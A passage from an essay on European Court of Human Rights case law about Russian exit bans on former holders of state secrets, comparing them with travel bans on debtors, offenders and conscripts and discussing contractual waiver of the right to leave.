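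To stop the designer from leaving, a state would need proof of the job, which is easier to find than proof of an intention to reveal secrets. It would also have to explain why it could not let the designer leave and make it a crime to join a foreign weapons programme. The natural answer is that a criminal penalty would do little to deter someone who never comes back. The Court has not had to decide whether that answer is sufficient.

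### Suitability and the weighing that did not happen

The suitability test comes from German constitutional law, where judges also ask whether a milder measure would work and then whether the gain is worth the burden. The Strasbourg judges use the same ideas but don't strictly follow this structure, and they rarely use the word "suitability".

Jing (2023), in *The ECtHR's suitability test in national security cases*, sorted the Court's national security judgments into two groups. When a state restricts political speech, political parties or certain parts of private life, the Court considers the foundations of a democratic society to be at stake, and the government must prove that the danger is real and the measure highly effective. For other rights the Court defers much more to the state, and a measure fails only if it is manifestly ineffective. Jing puts exit bans on former holders of secrets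 in the second group, along with secret surveillance and closed trials, and treats *Bartik* as a case in which the defect was serious enough for the ban to fail anyway. Jing also points out that Russia offered no facts or statistics on the ban's effects, Bartik did not try to prove that the ban was useless, and the Court relied on inference.

The classification is useful, but the Russian cases fit the lenient group badly. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), which Jing puts in the strict group, British courts had forbidden newspapers to print details from *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir, and kept the orders in force after the book had come out abroad. By then the orders could not keep the contents secret, because everyone could read them. Bartik's secrets, by contrast, were still secret, and the Court could only point out that he might reveal them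 in some other way. That possibility made his ban imperfect, but not manifestly ineffective.

Jing also finds that the Court usually accepts a general description of the danger when a state restricts a right of this type, and demands details mainly in cases about detention and fair trials. Yet in *Soltysyak* the Court rejected the abduction claim because nobody had assessed the individual, and both there and in *Berkovich* it required a particularly compelling justification. The most likely reason for this close scrutiny is that Russia was the last member state with such a ban and had promised to end it when it joined the Council of Europe. If so, a government in a different position might get the more deferential treatment that Jing describes, and a partly effective ban would have a better chance of being upheld.

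By finding the ban useless, the Court also avoided having to weigh security against freedom. Judges in Strasbourg cannot easily tell how much damage a rocket engineer's memories could do. Even if they could, security and freedom have no common unit, an objection to judicial balancing that Jing takes from the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis. Because a useless ban does not protect security, the Court could rule for the applicant without disputing the government's claim that the secrets were vital.

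The judges looked closely only at the burden on the applicants, because they had already decided that the travel bans did not protect secrets. They noted that Bartik had gone twenty-four years without foreign travel. They found that Soltysyak had borne a disproportionate burden that "undermined the essence of his right" (§ 54), and they dwelt on Boldyrev, who could not attend his mother's funeral.

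If Russia had proved that the ban prevented one leak in ten, the Court would have had to decide whether preventing those leaks justified years of lost travel for everyone the ban affected. The applicants in *Berkovich* estimated that the restrictions affected hundreds of thousands of Russians (§ 112). The Court did not indicate in any of the three cases how it would make that judgment.

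## How much the age of a secret counts

The age of Bartik's secrets was not the reason he won in Strasbourg. But if a travel ban protects secrets at all, the case for it should weaken as the years pass, because most secrets lose their value over time. Engineers replace a missile with a better one, an army redraws its plans, or an informer retires or dies.

The judgments involve three considerations that are easy to confuse. The first is the time since the person last had access to secrets, which Russia used to set the end of its bans. The second is whether disclosing the information would still do harm. The third is how long the person has been unable to travel, which is a burden on him whether or not the secret is still sensitive. The time since last access does not settle whether disclosure would still do harm. An engineer who last saw a drawing ten years ago may still know the weak points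 of a missile now in service, and a clerk may have handled a file last week whose contents newspapers had already printed.

### Bartik's dates

The table shows how far apart these measures were in Bartik's case. Figures are rounded to the nearest year, except where months matter.

| Date | Event | Since last access, by the government's date | Since 1989 | Without foreign travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
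| 1977 | Bartik joins Raduga | – | – | 0 |
| 1989 | His access becomes "virtually nil", by his own account | – | 0 | 12 years |
| 14 August 1996 | He hands in his top-secret workbooks | 0 | 7 years | 19 years |
| 17 March 1997 | The passport office refuses him a travel passport | 7 months | 8 years | 20 years |
| 24 September 1999 | The Moscow City Court upholds the ban | 3 years | 10 years | 22 years |
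| 14 August 2001 | The ban ends | 5 years | 12 years | 24 years |

Bartik said his access to state secrets had ended in 1989, and the government said it had lasted until he resigned in 1996. Both may have been right. The government said he had kept a notebook and workbooks with top-secret contents until he left (*Bartik*, § 45). But the workbooks held extracts from other documents, and he could have kept old extracts for years without learning anything new. A five-year ban counted from 1989 would have ended in 1994, two years before he resigned. The Court recorded both accounts but did not need to choose between them, because on its reasoning the ban would not have kept even a recently learned secret from foreigners.

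In § 48, the Court criticised the commission and the Moscow courts for examining only the "formal issue" of whether the information Bartik once had access to was still sensitive. They had not asked whether it was still necessary to keep him from travelling privately, or whether a less restrictive measure would do. A finding that a secret is still sensitive therefore cannot justify an exit ban by itself. But the Court did not call current sensitivity irrelevant, and if the information had become harmless, there would have been nothing left to protect.

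The question is also hard for a court to answer. The Moscow judges relied on Raduga's deputy director for security, whose agency had recommended the refusal. A security officer has little to gain from declaring a document harmless and a lot to lose if he is wrong. In Berkovich's case, the City Court noted that no review of the information's classification was due until 2009, the year his ban ended (*Berkovich*, § 11), but a review date is not evidence of what the review will find.

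### Five years for everyone

Russian law counted the travel ban from a person's last access to secrets because employers' records make that date easy to establish. But the date has little to do with how long the secrets remain dangerous to disclose. Bartik, Soltysyak, Berkovich, Ilchenko and Yenin were all banned from travelling abroad for five years from last access, although their knowledge ranged from rocket design to the identities of informants.

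Revealing an informant's name can put the informant in danger for as long as they live. If keeping Yenin in Russia protected the people in those FSB documents, they needed that protection just as much on 29 July 2015, the day after his ban ended, so the fixed period was too short. The theft file that Burnayev had read probably lost most of its sensitivity once the investigation was over, which would make a fixed period too long in his case.

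The law allowed contracts to set shorter periods and the Inter-agency Commission to impose longer ones. But the applicants in *Berkovich* said that their contracts followed a standard template with no specified length (§ 92), and the military courts refused to cut Yenin's period to two and a half years. In June 2011 the Commission set up a working group to devise a method for fixing each person's period according to how much he knew. The group drafted two federal laws, a presidential decree and two government resolutions (§ 111), but section 15 of the Entry and Exit Act had not changed when the Court gave judgment almost seven years after the group was set up.

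The ban on Litavrin's travel depended little on the age of the secrets he knew. It ended on 15 December 2011. If officials also counted five years from his last access to secrets, that access was in December 2006, and his knowledge was at most about a year old when he went on holiday abroad in 2007. The authorities refused him a passport in October 2009, when his knowledge was almost three years old. Apart from the age of his secrets, the only relevant change was that he had left the army.

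A fixed period still has advantages. Officials can defend it without explaining a secret to a judge, and a firm maximum protects people from an indefinite ban. The applicants in *Berkovich* wanted both attention to their individual circumstances and a length they could know in advance, but a period that depends on what each person knows is harder to predict than a flat five years. A state could partly meet both aims by setting a short standard period and requiring officials to prove the need for anything longer.

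### Soltysyak's extra months

A maximum only helps if somebody enforces it. Soltysyak's ban ran past the five years, as these dates from *Soltysyak* (§§ 9-11) show.

| Date | Event | Since last access |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2003 | Last access to information on rocket test launches | 0 |
| 21 May 2004 | The army orders his retirement | 5 months |
| 11 May 2005 | The passport service tells him that he may not leave until August 2009 | 1 year 5 months |
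| 16 December 2008 | The five years end | 5 years |
| August 2009 | The ban ends, according to the notice | 5 years 8 months |

Although Soltysyak had not disputed that the ban was lawful, the judges noticed the discrepancy in the government's own dates and held that about the last eight months of the ban had no basis in law or in his contract (§§ 42-43 and 55). The government did not explain why the ban ran until August 2009. Five years before that was August 2004, after his retirement, so an official may have counted from the wrong event.

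This part of the ruling does not mean that a ban of five years and eight months is too long. If the Commission had extended his ban, as the Act allowed, the extra months would probably have had a legal basis, but they would still have had to pass the necessity test like the rest of the ban.

### The length of the ban as a burden

In *Bartik* (§ 51) the Court called five years "a considerable period" and added that the ban must have been particularly heavy on a man who had not been abroad since 1977.

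Bartik's travel was restricted for twenty-four years, but Russia was violating the Convention for only the last three years and three months, after it took effect there. For most of the twenty-four years he lived under Soviet exit controls, which restricted nearly everyone. The full period is still fair to consider, because a five-year ban is harder on a man who has never been able to visit his relatives abroad than on one who saw them last summer.

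An applicant could also win without such a history. Soltysyak had been able to travel on a service passport before he retired. The Court found his burden disproportionate because the ban had lasted "more than five years" after his job ended (§ 54). But a few paragraphs earlier, it had limited its assessment of necessity to the period up to 16 December 2008, which was less than five years even if his service ended in January 2004, the earliest date in the judgment. The judges seem to have counted the unlawful months again as part of the burden. The slip made no difference to the result, but it suggests that they did not treat any particular number of years as the limit.

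In *Berkovich*, the judges left the question of duration to the last stage of their analysis, which they never reached, so they did not examine how long any of the ten bans had lasted. The bans ranged from a little over three years for Litavrin to five for Garkusha, counting from the end of the job, and both men won. A government cannot infer from these cases that three years would be acceptable, because a shorter ban might have made a difference only at that last stage.

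Under *Berkovich*, a state must ensure that a restriction is justified "from the outset and throughout its duration", in the light of evolving circumstances (§ 96). A ban that was reasonable in its first year may therefore become unjustified in its fourth, so the state has to keep reviewing it. The Russian law set an end date but did not provide for any review before then.

### A six-year-old security report

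The Court has dealt more directly with the age of a secret in a case about a newspaper. In the spring of 1987 *Bluf!*, a left-wing weekly in Amsterdam, obtained a 1981 quarterly report by the BVD, the Dutch internal security service. The report showed that the service was interested in the Dutch Communist Party and the anti-nuclear movement, among others. An investigating judge had the whole print run seized on 29 April, before the paper came out. The staff reprinted it overnight and sold it the next day in streets crowded for the Queen's birthday. The authorities allowed the sale because they feared disorder, but a Dutch court later ordered the issue withdrawn from circulation.

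In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995) the Court held that the withdrawal violated freedom of expression. The Court considered it "open to question" whether the report was sensitive enough to justify stopping its distribution (§ 41), because the report was six years old and fairly general, and the BVD had marked it only "Confidential", a low grade. But the Court did not decide the case on the report's age. It left open whether the original seizure had been necessary, and ruled against the withdrawal because so many people had already been able to read the report (§§ 43-45).

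The head of the BVD admitted at the time that the individual items in the report were perhaps no longer state secrets, but argued that together they gave an overview of what the service knew and how it worked (§ 9). The Court used the admission against the government and did not answer the argument about the overview.

That argument matters for people as well as for documents. By 2001, any single test result that Bartik remembered may have been useless, while his nineteen years' experience of how rockets are designed was still useful. If so, the date of his last document is a bad measure of how old his knowledge was. A government could also abuse the argument to defend a ban of any length, because an overview has no obvious expiry date. The judges could read the BVD report and see how general it was, but they cannot inspect an engineer's memory in the same way.

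### International texts on time limits

Well before the Russian cases, diplomats and lawyers had argued about time limits on travel bans for people who knew secrets, largely because of the Soviet Union. Vladimir Slepak, a Moscow radio engineer, applied to emigrate to Israel in 1970. Soviet officials refused, saying he knew secrets, and did not let him leave until 1987.

In November 1986, about thirty experts adopted a declaration on the right to leave and return at a meeting in Strasbourg organised by the International Institute of Human Rights (Hannum, *The Strasbourg Declaration on the Right to Leave and Return*, 1987). The declaration is not a treaty and binds no state. *The Right of Everyone to Leave Any Country, Including His Own* (1988), a statement by the International League for Human Rights to a United Nations body, compares it with three other drafts, from 1963, 1972 and 1988. The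 League reported that all four allowed a ban based on military secrets only for a limited time and only if there was a clear, imminent and serious danger to the state.

The League was a campaigning organisation and was describing agreement among experts, not governments. Still, the second requirement, that the danger be imminent, is much stricter than a time limit. Hardly any former employee poses an imminent danger for five years, so a state that took this requirement seriously could rarely justify a ban as long as Russia's.

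Governments accepted a weaker version soon afterwards. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the states of Europe. Its meeting in Vienna ran from November 1986 to January 1989 and ended with the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting 1986* (1989), a political commitment without the force of a treaty. In paragraph 17 of its provisions on human contacts, the CSCE states dealt with people whom a government refuses permission to travel for reasons of national security. They promised that:

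- any restriction would be "as short as possible", within "strictly warranted time limits";
- the person could have the refusal reviewed within six months, and at regular intervals after that if necessary;
- the review would take account of changes such as the time since the person last did security work;
- people would learn, before they took up such work, whether and how it could affect their applications to travel.

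The Soviet law of May 1991 fulfilled the last of these promises by requiring employers to warn people when hiring them. Russia did badly on the others. Bartik waited eleven months for the commission's answer and two and a half years for the first court ruling. The courts in Soltysyak's case ruled within two months, but the quick review did little to help him because they did not consider whether his knowledge had become outdated.

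The Vienna text is more lenient towards states than the Human Rights Committee's General Comment of 1999, since it accepts that a state may refuse travel because of security work and regulates only the length and manner of the refusal. The Court did not cite the Vienna text in any of the three judgments, but its rule in *Berkovich* that a restriction must be justified throughout its duration comes close to the Vienna promise of regular review.

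### A condition or one factor among several

These authorities are consistent with two different rules. Under the stricter rule, the ban must end once the information is harmless, however serious the state's other reasons are. Under the looser rule, officials and judges weigh the information's age together with factors such as the gravity of the possible harm and the reason for the trip. Paragraph 17 of the Vienna document takes the looser approach, as did Russia's Constitutional Court when it told officials to consider how confidential the information still was.

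The argument for allowing a travel ban only while the secret could still do harm is that a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, and keeping a harmless fact from foreigners does not serve national security. This rule also gives the person under the ban something definite to contest. If the secret's age is only one factor, a government can concede that the secret is old but reply that the destination is risky and the person knew a great deal, and a judge who defers to the security service will probably accept this.

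Courts easily treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one, as the Moscow courts did in Bartik's case. Sensitivity is also a matter of degree, since a test result may be highly sensitive in the first year, somewhat sensitive in the third and hardly sensitive at all in the eighth. A yes-or-no question has the same answer in the first and third years, but a judge who weighs age as a factor can allow a short trip in the third year that he would have refused in the first.

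The strict rule is harder to defend when a travel ban is meant to protect the person rather than the secret. Kidnappers might target a retired engineer without knowing that his knowledge is out of date. A state with real evidence of a kidnapping plot might have grounds to act even if the secret was worthless.

The best reading of the cases seems to combine the two rules. Any ban that exists to protect secrets should end once the information is harmless. While the information is still sensitive, its age should affect how much the state may restrict the person and for how long. The Court has not had to say this, because no applicant showed that his secrets were stale.

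An applicant would find it very hard to show that a secret is no longer sensitive. To explain why a rocket design no longer mattered, Bartik would have had to discuss the design, which he had promised not to do. He also could not know what Raduga, his former employer, had built since he left. Raduga knew both the design and its own later work. A rule about current sensitivity therefore helps applicants only if the state has to prove that the secret is still worth protecting, and if the judge can check this with someone other than the employer who asked for the ban.

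## Blanket rules and individual decisions

Even if exit bans did keep secrets safe, Russia's ban would still have been defective because nobody decided whether a particular person needed to stay in the country. Officials checked only whether the person had once had access to secrets and had signed a contract, whatever the purpose of the trip. Judges who heard complaints usually checked the same two facts.

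Under section 15 of the Entry and Exit Act, the right to leave "may be temporarily restricted" (*Soltysyak*, § 17). Officials could therefore have let people leave the country, but in practice they treated the restriction as mandatory.

The Court had seen the same practice in Bulgaria. Teodor Stamose, a student in Missouri, broke the terms of his visa by abandoning his studies and taking a job. The United States deported him in October 2003, and Bulgaria then barred him from travelling to any country for two years. Bulgarian law left the decision to the police, but they gave no reasons for it, and the courts said they could not review it. In *Stamose v. Bulgaria* (2012) the Court called the ban "blanket and indiscriminate" (§ 34). It listed factors the police could have considered, including how serious the breach was, whether he was likely to break another country's rules, and his family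 situation (§ 35). A ban can therefore be blanket because of how officials apply it, even if the law gives them a choice.

### Boldyrev and his parents

Igor Boldyrev joined the army in February 1987. He was an only son, and his parents lived in Tallinn, Estonia. His father, born in 1929, and his mother, born in 1930, were both retired and disabled. During his service he visited them more than ten times and reported each trip to his superiors.

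He left the army on 6 February 2007. In November he applied for a travel passport and attached medical certificates to show that his parents were in poor health and that he needed to see them. The migration service refused, because he had known state secrets, and told him that he could not leave Russia until 22 January 2012. (The judgment dates the refusal letter to December 2010, which must be a slip, since a court had already ruled on the refusal by then.)

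The Moscow City Court upheld the ban on 24 April 2008, holding that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance" (*Berkovich*, § 19). The Supreme Court agreed two months later, and in December he complained to Strasbourg. On 9 November 2009 his mother died in Tallinn. He applied for a travel passport to attend her funeral but got no reply. He received a passport in 2012.

The phrase about legal significance was a fair description of how Russian courts then read the law. Illness in the family had no bearing on whether the conditions for a ban were met. The European Court objected to this approach, saying that the circumstances were exceptional and that the authorities should have examined the applicant's request "with particular care and scrutiny" (§ 96). It compared his case with *Lind v. Russia* (2007), in which the authorities had not let a detainee out to see his dying father.

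Anyone who had looked at Boldyrev's file would have found an alternative to a refusal, such as a passport valid for one week. They might also have found reasons for caution, since Estonia had joined NATO in 2004. But no official or judge gave such a reason, so the Court had none to weigh against his wish to travel there for a funeral.

### The 2012 ruling of Russia's Constitutional Court

Ilchenko, the former General Headquarters officer, had asked Russia's Constitutional Court to strike down section 15 and the matching section of the State Secrets Act. The court's *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of 7 June 2012 № 14-П* (2012) left both sections in force but gave them a binding interpretation, under which access to secrets could no longer be the sole basis for a ban. In every case the authorities had to weigh what the person had handled at work, how secret it still was when he applied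 to travel, why he wanted to go, and any other circumstances relevant to whether the ban was necessary. At least on paper, this would have made the illness of Boldyrev's parents relevant, but he had lost his case in Moscow four years earlier.

The ruling also applied to judges. A court that stopped once it had established access would itself be restricting the right to leave disproportionately.

The list is sensible but omits the destination and the length of the trip, though "other circumstances" could cover both. More seriously, the operative part did not settle who had to prove whether the information was still sensitive.

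In *Berkovich* (§ 96) the Court found that the ruling had changed nothing in the cases before it. Four of the ten applicants, Samasadkin, Yenin, Garkusha and Burnayev, had their first court hearings after June 2012, and all four lost twice. In Burnayev's case, even the original decision came after the ruling. On 22 April 2013 the head of the Krasnodar office of the FSB barred him from private travel only because he had once had access to the theft file. The regional court upheld the ban in July and the Supreme Court in October. The Court saw no sign in any of the cases that judges had asked whether the ban was needed or could achieve its purpose.

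Four cases are limited evidence about a whole country, but the Constitutional Court had given much the same instruction before, with as little effect. In 2005 it dismissed a complaint by Vyacheslav Khlyustov, a Moscow debtor, about another part of section 15, while noting that bans depended on "specific factual circumstances" as well as formal grounds. That July a district court upheld a new ban on him because it met the formal requirements.

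The Court did not explain why Russian judges resisted. One likely reason is that the Constitutional Court had upheld the statute, so a judge could still apply its text and cite the ruling as approval. Another is that Russian courts were used to asking whether a restriction had a basis in law, and could be strict about it. In October 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an army instruction that made civilian staff with access to confidential information ask permission for private trips, because only a federal law could restrict a right (§ 59). Whether a lawful ban is necessary is a different question, and to find a ban unnecessary a judge must disagree with a security service about risk.

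### Bans on suspects and offenders

States also stop people from leaving while they await trial, serve a sentence, owe money or avoid military service. The Court accepts that all of these can be legitimate reasons for a travel ban, and it has decided many more of these cases than cases about secrets. The rule in *Berkovich* that a ban must remain justified for as long as it lasts comes from these other cases.

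The Court is fairly tolerant of travel restrictions on suspects awaiting trial. An order not to leave one's place of residence is a common alternative to prison, and its length alone does not make it disproportionate unless it lasts extremely long. The Court also considers whether the suspect requested permission to travel and whether the authorities refused, as it explained in its survey of earlier cases in *Khlyustov v. Russia* (2013) (§ 88). An order is therefore much easier to defend if it has a working procedure for exceptions.

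The Court is stricter about travel bans on people who have already been tried and given a suspended sentence. In *Vlasov and Benyash v. Russia* (2016), Russia refused travel passports to Vlasov, convicted of smuggling, and Benyash, convicted of extortion, because they were still on probation. The refusal had some basis, since Russian probation officers have no powers abroad and Benyash had to report to them twice a month. But nobody had explained why a short trip would stop him from reporting on time (§ 35).

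The Court held that a ban on a convicted person must rest on "concrete elements" showing that the risk continues (§ 34). In Strasbourg, the Russian government argued that Vlasov had two smuggling convictions and that smuggling involves crossing borders. This is a reasonable argument, and a ban with that explanation might have survived. But no Russian official or judge had mentioned it when refusing him the passport, and the Court would not "speculate" about whether a good reason had existed (§ 36). For a secrets ban, this means that a government cannot justify an automatic refusal by identifying a danger for the first time in Strasbourg.

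The Russian authorities could make exceptions quickly when they chose. Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, could not get a passport for years because of a suspended sentence. In April 2017 an attacker threw green dye in his face and damaged his eye. On 3 May he asked to go to Spain for surgery, and he had a passport the next day. The Court later awarded him €2,000 for the earlier refusals (*European Court Orders Russia to Compensate Navalny for Passport Restrictions*, The Moscow Times, 2018). Boldyrev, who asked to attend a funeral, never received a reply.

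### Bans on debtors

A debt is easier to assess than a secret because both sides can calculate the amount. In April 2003 a court ordered Khlyustov to repay about 362,000 roubles, then roughly €10,000, to a man who had paid him to build a house and later sued him. He did not pay voluntarily, and he had sold his car to his wife, a sale that a court later annulled. The bailiffs issued six travel bans between November 2003 and May 2005. He said he learned of the first when border officers at the airport stopped him from boarding a plane to Egypt with his family.

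The Russian government argued that the ban was a last resort against a man who was hiding his property. That may well have been true, but the bailiffs had written only that he had not paid, and the Court observed that their wording "did not evolve with the passage of time" (*Khlyustov*, § 99). Renewing the ban every six months therefore did not amount to reviewing it. The Russian courts quashed one of the bans, but on the ground that it did not state how long it would last.

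In *Riener v. Bulgaria* (2006) the sum was much larger, at least €150,000 in unpaid tax. Bulgaria kept the applicant, whose husband and daughter lived in Austria, from leaving for nine years. The Court agreed that a debt of this size could justify limits on her rights, but it also examined how the tax office had tried to collect it. The authorities had frozen $50,000 of her money, never seized it, and eventually returned it. They had never enquired about her assets in Austria. Each year an official noted that she still owed the tax, and the ban continued automatically.

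The Court concluded from this that a state may not keep such a ban in place for long without periodically reassessing it, a rule that applies well beyond tax. The reassessment must cover whether the authorities have made reasonable efforts to collect the debt by other means and whether the debtor's departure would reduce the chance of payment (§ 124). The ban also may not become a punishment for being unable to pay (§ 123).

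### The conscripts who lost

The Finnish brothers Vesa and Lauri Peltonen moved to Sweden in 1986 and did not answer their call-up for military service. In 1990 the Finnish embassy in Stockholm refused to give either of them a passport, which confined them to the Nordic countries. Finland could keep refusing until they turned thirty. The brothers complained to different international bodies, and both lost.

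In *Peltonen v. Finland* (1995), the European Commission of Human Rights found for Finland. The Finnish statute was more flexible than the Russian rule, although it looked almost as rigid because a man of military age had to show why he should receive a passport. It required officials to consider the applicant's family life, health and livelihood, and allowed them to issue a passport for a shorter period. Peltonen had not raised any such reasons in the Finnish courts, and he could apply again at any time. The Commission also gave Finland wide discretion in organising its national defence, but noted that the embassy could have offered him a shorter-term passport on its own initiative.

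Lauri complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose later comment on state secrets the Court would quote. In *Peltonen v. Finland* (1994), the Committee pointed out that the drafters of the Covenant had agreed that nobody could use the right to leave to escape national service. It accepted restrictions on men who had not yet served. One member, Bertil Wennergren, disagreed. He argued that Finland was no longer keeping a conscript at home, because Lauri had already left, and was instead using the passport to press him to return.

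Vesa's ban could have lasted longer than any of the others compared here, and it is the only one that survived.

| Case | Reason for the ban | Length | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peltonen* (Vesa) | Missed call-up | Up to about ten years | Military service, good personal reasons, or his thirtieth birthday |
| *Riener* | Tax debt | Nine years | Payment, full security, or expiry of the debt |
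| *Khlyustov* | Private debt | Almost two years | Payment or a settlement |
| *Vlasov* | Suspended sentence | Less than a year and a half | End of the sentence |
| *Stamose* | Breach of a US visa | Two years | The end date |
| *Boldyrev* | Knowledge of secrets | Almost five years after leaving the army | The end date |

The difference is partly that Vesa still owed Finland his service, which it could not obtain while he stayed away. He could also end the ban by doing that service or by giving officials a good reason to lift it. Debtors can sometimes end a ban too, which may be why the Court accepts such bans in principle and looks closely at how officials apply them. A former holder of secrets has no comparable way to end his ban, and he owes only silence, which he can keep abroad as well as at home.

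### Milder measures

Unlike the UN Committee's General Comment, the Court does not require states always to choose the mildest measure available. If it did, Finland would have lost its case. But a state that ignores obvious alternatives has difficulty proving that a ban is necessary, as happened to Russia in *Bartik* and to Bulgaria in the case involving the frozen $50,000.

A state can take milder measures than a blanket travel ban against people who know secrets. It can require them to report trips and any approach by a foreign official, brief them on the methods of foreign spies, ban particular destinations, issue a passport for a single trip, and prosecute anyone who reveals what they know. The threat of prosecution matters because most travellers come home, as Boldyrev did from Tallinn more than ten times.

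None of these milder measures would stop a determined traitor. A report does not show whom a traveller met, and one afternoon is enough for a meeting. But milder measures should be compared with what an actual ban achieves, not with a perfect ban, which none of them could match. In the Court's view, an actual ban achieves very little, so even a modest reporting duty may protect secrets nearly as well.

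### A secrets ban with real review

If a state fixed everything that the Court criticised in § 96 of *Berkovich*, its security service would have to give written reasons specific to the person and consider milder measures, and an independent judge would review the ban every six months.

There is a good case that a ban based on individual review could pass. The Court has never ruled out knowledge of secrets as a justification for an exit ban, and in *Stamose* (§ 36) it was open to the idea that even a ban for visa offences might be justified "in certain compelling situations". Protecting a weapons programme is at least as serious a matter as enforcing visa rules. Individual review could also supply the kind of evidence that Russia lacked in *Soltysyak*. The abduction argument failed there for want of evidence, which suggests that the judges might have listened to a proper assessment. An official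 who reviews individual cases might find that one retired engineer in a thousand has debts and a new contact at a foreign embassy, and could let the other 999 travel.

However, a careful procedure does not make up for a travel ban's failure to protect secrets. The Court said in *Berkovich* (§ 97) that a restriction, even on soldiers, "must in all cases be capable of achieving its protective function". A state would have to show for each person that travel added a danger that did not exist at home. It would probably also need the particularly compelling justification that the Court demanded of Russia.

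Individual review may also burden the wrong people. A security officer would regard relatives abroad and frequent trips as warning signs, but they are also the reasons a ban hurts. Boldyrev, with both parents in a NATO country, might have done worse under such a review than a colleague who only wanted a beach holiday. The Constitutional Court's list would have required a judge to weigh his reason for going, which would probably have helped him. But the more officials weigh reasons, the more the traveller has to ask permission, as under China's pre-approval rules. The General Comment says that freedom to leave may not depend on the purpose of the trip. Weighing reasons is compatible with that only if a good reason can count in the traveller's favour and the lack of one cannot count against him. In Lauri Peltonen's case, the Committee noted that he wanted a passport for holidays, and this did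 not help him.

The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the law forbids or allows travel by default. A law that bans all former holders of secrets from travelling unless they obtain an exemption would probably fail, because the state would still have to justify the general ban and could not point to an unperformed duty, as Finland did. A law that leaves them free to travel but allows a short ban on a named person, based on evidence about that person, has a reasonable chance of being upheld. It would affect very few people, so a security service might well see little value in it.

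Even that law would need to give people a workable way to contest the evidence. Under *Stamose* (§ 49), a person must be able to put forward every argument that bears on proportionality, which is difficult if the security service's file is secret. Britain has dealt with this problem in other security cases by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against it on the person's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss it with that person, so an engineer might never learn which friend or debt had led to his travel ban.

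## Whether a worker can sign the right away

Russia also argued that the applicants had agreed to their bans. In *Soltysyak* and *Berkovich* the government said that the men had chosen their jobs and signed contracts that allowed a temporary travel ban. It had paid them more in return, 20 per cent more in Soltysyak's case, and expected them to keep their word. It added that Soltysyak had been a soldier and that military service was a special case. If this was right, the men had given up their right to leave in exchange for pay, so the state had not taken it from them.

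### What the applicants had signed

Russia could not easily use this argument against Bartik. His first undertaking, from 1977, covered only secrecy. In the 1989 undertaking, he acknowledged only that he had "been informed of" the prohibition on travel abroad, which is not a promise to accept it after leaving his job. His last undertaking, from 1994, did not mention travel. The Moscow City Court nevertheless noted the 1989 clause when it upheld his ban (*Bartik*, § 15).

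Bartik argued to the Court that the ban was unlawful because the 1996 Act covered people who had signed an employment contract providing for a travel restriction, and he had signed none. On the wording of the Act, he seems to have been right. The Court held that the statutes gave the ban a legal basis and did not answer his point directly, but when it assessed the burden on him, it mentioned that the 1994 undertaking had no travel clause (§ 51).

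In the next case, *Soltysyak*, the applicant had signed a standard contract on 1 September 1999 in which he accepted "a temporary restriction on my rights". The government argued that the contract, his pay rise and his military rank distinguished him from Bartik, a civilian scientist (*Soltysyak*, § 46).

The dates of the contracts weaken the claim that the men knew what they were choosing when they took the job. Soltysyak signed his after almost sixteen years in the army, and Ilchenko signed his in December 2004, after about nineteen years. Both had started work under Soviet rules that restricted nearly everyone's travel, so they had not chosen a job with a travel ban over one without a ban. By the time they signed, other Russians could travel. If the men had refused, they would have lost their access to secrets and probably their careers.

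### What counts as a waiver

People can give up some Convention rights, and lawyers call this a waiver. The Court has worked out the rules mainly in criminal cases, where a suspect may, for example, decline a lawyer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Waiver of the guarantees of a fair trial* (2025), a summary by the Court's staff, a waiver is valid only if:

- it is unequivocal;
- the person makes it voluntarily, on an informed choice, and can reasonably foresee the consequences;
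- safeguards accompany it that match the importance of the right;
- it does not run counter to an important public interest.

In *Berkovich* (§ 97), the judges found the alleged waiver "neither unambiguous nor fully consensual". It was not fully consensual because the men had no influence over the terms of their standard contracts and could keep their jobs only with a valid security clearance. The judges referred to Samasadkin's contract with the FSB, under which he would lose his clearance, and then his job, if he or a relative even applied to live abroad.

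They did not explain why the waiver was ambiguous. The most likely reason is that the contracts did not say how long the ban would last. A worker who signed could not tell whether he was giving up one year of travel or ten.

A printed form can still record a real choice. The Court has doubted the value of a pre-printed "No lawyer sought" that a suspect signs without proper safeguards, but it accepted a waiver of legal help in *Sklyar v. Russia* (2017). For plea bargains, it requires a judge to review the content of the deal and whether the parties reached it fairly. Nothing in the Russian cases suggests that anyone independent reviewed the secrecy contracts in this way.

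Russia cited *Kwiatkowska v. Italy* (2000), in which a woman had waived some of her procedural rights in a murder case. But a defendant waives such rights for one trial, on a charge she knows, while the Russian applicants agreed to the travel ban years in advance, without knowing who would fall ill during it.

For some rights, consent makes little or no difference. A prisoner cannot agree to inhuman conditions, and a person who agrees to detention does not lose the protection of the right to liberty. In *Buzadji v. the Republic of Moldova* (2016), the applicant had asked for house arrest, but the Court did not treat this as a waiver.

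The Court has not included the right to leave a country among the rights that nobody can waive. The judges examined how freely the applicants had signed, which would have been unnecessary if the right could never be waived. The Court's guide to Protocol No. 4 lists an alleged waiver among the factors that affect how severe a restriction is. A worker's consent can therefore count in the state's favour, but it does not stop the worker from complaining.

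### Other jobs with conditions attached

The judges in *Berkovich* compared the contracts with two cases about conditions of employment. The first was *Sørensen and Rasmussen v. Denmark* (2006), decided by the Court's Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the most important cases. Morten Sørensen, a 21-year-old about to start university, took a ten-week holiday job with a company that hired only members of certain trade unions, as its application form stated. He refused to pay the union's subscription because he had heard holiday workers did not get full membership, and the company dismissed him after three weeks. In court he also objected to the union's politics. Ove Rasmussen, a gardener who had been unemployed for a while, rejoined a union he disagreed with to get work at a nursery.

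Denmark argued that both men had known about the union membership condition when they accepted their jobs. The Court replied that a worker who accepts a job on such terms does not give up the right to stay out of a union (§ 56). The men would not have been hired if they had refused, and job applicants are often vulnerable and "only too eager to comply" (§ 59). The Court reached this conclusion even though such agreements covered less than 10 per cent of Danish employees and Sørensen could have found other holiday work. Twelve judges found for Sørensen and fifteen for Rasmussen. The difference is reasonable, as a student looking for holiday work was under much less pressure than a gardener in a trade where these agreements were common.

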